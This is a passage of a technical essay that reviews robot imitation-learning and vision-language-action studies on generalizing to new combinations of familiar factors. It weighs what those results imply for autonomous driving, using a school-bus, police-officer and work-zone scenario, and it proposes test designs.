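Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, measured which visual changes hurt a robot most. A mobile robot had to pick up one of six named objects from a cabinet top, using a network trained on more than 115,000 demonstrations:

| Change from training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.7% |
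| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |
| New table texture and background | 55.6% |
| New table texture and surrounding objects | 50.0% |

The camera angle never varied in training, which probably explains why changing it hurt performance the most. Two changes at once were about as hard as the harder one alone, and the same was true in simulation for 16 of 21 pairs of changes. The real tests were small, with about 36 trials for each table-texture result, so 52.8% and 50.0% differ by one success. The textures and objects were new to the robot, so this experiment tested unfamiliar values rather than new combinations of familiar ones.

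Only 35.2% of the demonstrations came from settings like the test. The rest showed other places and tasks, such as opening a fridge, and including them made the robot much more robust. That favours sharing one network among tasks, but the added demonstrations may have helped simply by making the dataset larger. When Xie and colleagues cut the mixed dataset to the size of the narrow one, the robot trained on it did about as well as the one trained on the narrow dataset under most changes, but worse with new surrounding objects (44.4% against 75.0%).

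Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, did test a robot on combinations missing from its training data. Their WidowX arm had to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. The fork's type and position, the container, the table height and the table texture each had four values, which makes 1,024 combinations. The researchers started from one basic arrangement and changed one factor at a time, which took only 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 combinations, and recorded ten demonstrations of each.

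The test changed two factors at once, in 90 combinations missing from training, and the robot succeeded in 59. It succeeded in only 28 when it trained without an earlier collection of robot recordings, and in 22 when it had that collection but the new recordings lacked variation. The robot needed both the broad earlier data and deliberate variation in its own kitchen to reach 59.

Some factors combined much better than others. The robot succeeded in 8 of 9 tests that paired a new fork with a new table texture, but only 2 of 9 that paired a new fork position with a new table height. Texture changes only the image, while position and height both change the movement that the arm has to make. This limits what developers can conclude from Xie's tests on the real robot, which covered visual changes only. (The simulated pairs also included changes in the table's position.)

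Gao and colleagues also tried keeping the earlier changes as they added each new one, instead of returning to the basic arrangement every time. This made the 16 combinations more varied. In two new kitchens, the robot trained on this data succeeded in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 24 for the first method and 1 for training without variation. All of these robots used an undivided network, so a network can sometimes combine familiar factors without having separate modules.

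### Which combinations have to be in the training data?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, looked for the smallest sufficient training set. A simulated arm had to pick up one of four objects, put it into one of four containers and press one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks. They kept the total number of demonstrations the same and varied how many tasks they covered.

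After training on four tasks that together included every object, container and button once, the network succeeded on only 0.8% of the other tasks. With eight training tasks, it succeeded on 23.9%. With 16, chosen so that every pair of values (such as a particular object with a particular button) appeared exactly once, it succeeded on 78.2% of the remaining 48, nearly the same as the 78.6% after training on all 64.

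Wang and colleagues attribute the failures with small training sets mostly to trouble following the instruction. In one case, further training with a single demonstration per task raised success on the held-out tasks from 0.4% to 54.7%. One demonstration is very little for learning a new movement, so the network had probably learned the movements already but couldn't choose the right ones for an unfamiliar instruction.

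### Tests of vision-language-action models

VLAs start with much broader training, so they might be expected to handle new combinations better. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, tested this on models that other groups had developed. A simulated arm had to grasp one of five objects on a table. During training, each object appeared in three of five regions, and the test put it in the other two. The model was SmolVLA, a fairly small VLA:

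| Outcome | Familiar object and region | New pairing |
|---|---|---|
| Grasped the right object | 44% | 0% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Ended within 5 cm of the right object | 100% | 2% |

The arm could still grasp things, but it no longer went to the object named in the instruction. It had apparently learned each object's usual location instead of its appearance. When objects could be anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded 2% of the time, even after training on 100,000 demonstrations. A larger model, π0.5, succeeded 6% of the time.

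Yang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scene, Different Task*, found a similar shortcut in three larger VLAs, including π0.5. The robot had to put a coloured cube on a coloured plate. All the demonstrations matched the colours (blue cube on blue plate, for example), so they covered 4 of the 16 combinations. A longer version added a coloured button to press and covered 2 of 8. The table shows success rates in simulation across the three models:

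| Training method | Cube and plate, familiar | Cube and plate, new | With button, familiar | With button, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training of the whole model | 99–100% | 1–8% | 98–100% | 0.3–1% |
| Each step learned separately, then run in sequence | 99.5–100% | 13–26% | 99–100% | 0.3–6% |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 94–99% | 64–84% | 95–100% | 32–63% |

On a real robot arm, π0.5 with ordinary training succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with familiar combinations and 9 of 60 with new ones. In one failure, it picked up the blue cube as instructed but put it on the blue plate instead of the green one. In training, the cube's colour always predicted the plate, so the model could do well without using the part of the instruction that named the plate.

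Of these tests, the one in the table's second row comes closest to a simple division of work, and dividing the work helped only a little. Yang and colleagues' method keeps one network but changes its training. It takes an image from a familiar task, changes the instruction to a new combination, and trains the network so that its features for the current step work equally well in a real demonstration of that step from another task. With this training, the real arm succeeded in 43 of 60 trials with new combinations. That result comes from the method's developers, but Emukpere's separate test also showed the weakness of ordinary training.

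### What developers claim for newer systems

Two other recent systems have much higher reported scores, but so far the only figures come from their own developers. *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (Pikus, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Luma AI that separates understanding a task from moving the arm. In the team's tests, an existing VLM with 27 billion parameters chose the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes, but only 36% of its movement commands were correct. Training it on 40 simple simulated tasks raised the share of correct commands to 85%.

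On ten real tasks, the trained model succeeded in 29 of 30 trials, as did OpenAI's much larger GPT-6 Astra when it used Luma's control software. With different control software, Astra succeeded in only 36.7% of trials, so the software around a model can matter as much as the model. Luma's software includes a separate program that finds the objects named by the model and measures their 3D positions. The system therefore mixes modules and shared learning, and the company didn't test which part helped with new combinations. Its most striking examples, such as a checkmate on a real chessboard, are single demonstrations.

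*World Action Planner* (2026) adds a network that predicts the results of possible actions before the robot chooses one. On five tasks that combined familiar steps, the system succeeded 72% of the time, compared with 42% without the predictions. On two new tasks with a real robot, the success rate was 65% with the predictions and 10% without them.

### How far does the comparison with driving go?

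Driving has the same shortage of examples. The earlier road example had 16,000 combinations of object, pose, weather and road setting, but 200 well-chosen ones would include every pair of values. Covering pairs in this way worked for Wang and colleagues. They warn that longer tasks may need training on combinations of three or more values, and the same could be true of driving. Developers also can't control the weather on public streets, so many of the 200 would have to come from old recordings, test tracks or simulation.

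The difference between visual and physical factors probably carries over too. Rain changes how a school bus looks, much as a new texture changes how a table looks. But rain also makes the road slippery, which lengthens the stopping distance, and a downhill slope lengthens it further. A car that has learned about wet roads and hills separately may brake too late on a wet hill, even if it detects the bus perfectly. Developers should probably devote more of their data to combinations like this one.

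Much of the VLA evidence is about models ignoring their instructions, which doesn't carry over directly to road hazards. A passenger who asks for the station doesn't tell the car which hazards to look for, so the car can't fail in exactly the way SmolVLA did. It can still learn a similar shortcut from the scene, for example by expecting cones only at the edge of a road and overlooking one in the middle.

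Robots can also often try again, and they have more time. If a robot succeeds on 70% of attempts and its failures are independent, it will succeed within three attempts about 97% of the time. A car gets a kind of retry with each camera frame as it approaches a hazard, but an unfamiliar combination stays unfamiliar from frame to frame, and the car can't undo a collision. Luma's model takes 6.2 seconds per step on average, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 86 m.

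The success rates are also far too low for driving. A score of 78% on new combinations is impressive for a robot arm, but would be dangerous in a car. So the robot results are more useful for deciding what data to collect than for predicting a car's performance.

### A police officer, a school bus and a work zone

Suppose a car approaches a stopped school bus on a street where cones close the right lane. A police officer stands near the bus, waving an arm, and two children wait on the pavement. Separate detectors might produce these reports, all of them correct:

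| Detector | Report | What it suggests alone |
|---|---|---|
| School bus | Bus ahead, stationary, red lamps flashing | Stop and wait |
| Police officer | Officer in the road, waving | Follow the signal |
| Pedestrian | Two children on the pavement | Be ready to stop |
| Work zone | Cones closing the right lane | Move left |

The right action depends on whom the officer is waving at. If the signal is for the oncoming traffic, the car should stay where it is. If it is for the children, they are about to cross and the car must also stay. If it is for the car, the officer may want it to pass slowly on the left, since drivers in the United States generally have to obey an officer's directions even when a sign or signal says otherwise. (State laws on school buses differ, and a child stepping into the road would be a reason to stop in any case.)

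All three situations can produce the same four reports. Suppose the officer is waving at the car in 40% of such scenes and at someone else in the rest. A planner that receives only these reports can't do better than always waiting, which is wrong 40% of the time. Better detectors and more training data wouldn't change that. Wang and colleagues describe the same limit for modular robots, where a module's choice remains ambiguous if it doesn't receive the information needed to choose the right action.

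Engineers could solve this case by having the officer detector also report which way the officer is facing and pointing. The planner could then compare those directions with the positions of the car, the children and the oncoming traffic. But someone has to realise in advance that this relation matters. Twenty hazards form 1,140 groups of three, far too many for engineers to write a rule for every one.

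An integrated network can pass information about the officer's posture to the planner even if no one listed posture as something to detect. It could learn to recognise a wave towards the car from officers at ordinary junctions and flaggers at roadworks, then recognise the same gesture beside a school bus. This is the best argument for integration in this example, but it holds only if training makes the network use the information.

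The robot results may well not carry over to road hazards. If every recorded driver behind a flashing school bus waited, the network can match the recordings by responding to the lamps and ignoring the officer, much as the robot put the blue cube on the blue plate. It would do well on similar recordings but fail when an officer waved it through. If the recordings also included many flaggers waving cars past cones, the network might learn the opposite shortcut and drive on whenever it detected cones and a waving arm. Engineers could check for both shortcuts by simulating pairs of scenes that differ only in the direction the officer faces and seeing whether the planned path changes.

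The car does have the advantage that it can stop behind the bus, which is safe at low speed, while a slow VLM or a remote worker interprets the scene. A wrong answer would still make the car move off too early, as happened in Austin in January 2026.

### Testing new combinations on the road

Work zones suit such tests because they rearrange familiar things like cones, signs, lorries and workers. *ROADWork* (2024) collects images and video of work zones in 18 American cities, and argues that no two work zones are truly alike and that recognising their parts isn't enough to drive through them. *WorkDrive* (2026) says the collection has 4,375 videos, and reports that an earlier study, REACT-Drive, found systematic failures when ordinary VLMs planned paths through work zones.

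A researcher could train on 17 of the cities and test on the remaining one, which would have about 240 videos on average. This would be useful, but it wouldn't isolate new combinations, because a new city may also have barriers or signs that the network has never seen. To rule that out, the researcher would have to keep only the test scenes whose individual parts all appear in the other 17 cities. Researchers could also check what the car does next. According to *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving in Road Construction Zones* (2026), a project called Dash2Sim reconstructs driving logs from dashcam videos and introduces ROADWork4D-CL, a closed-loop test of planning.

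Comparing separate detectors with an integrated network would take a more controlled experiment. Both designs would start from the same pre-trained backbone and use the same sensors, labels and total computing power. One version of each design would train on data that included school buses on ordinary streets and work zones without school buses, but no school buses in work zones. A second version would train on a dataset of the same size that included school buses in work zones. Comparing the two versions' errors on such scenes would show how much the missing combination hurt, apart from how hard the scenes are anyway.

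The researcher would then compare detection rates at the same number of false alarms. Suppose the integrated network finds 94% of the buses when training included the combination and 80% when it didn't, while the separate detectors find 92% and 84%. The integrated network would be better in familiar scenes and worse in new ones, but a single average could hide this. Reliably distinguishing an 85% detection rate from a 90% one takes roughly 690 buses per design if each design has its own test scenes, and possibly fewer if both use the same ones. Testing on that many buses would probably require simulation.

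Detection rates wouldn't show which design handles the officer example better, because every report in it was correct. To test that, a researcher should give each design a planner and pairs of scenes that differ only in whom the officer is waving at. The integrated network should be run twice, once passing all its features to the planner and once passing only boxes and labels like those from the separate detectors. If it chose the right action only when it passed all its features, the advantage would come from the extra information that reached the planner, not from better detection.
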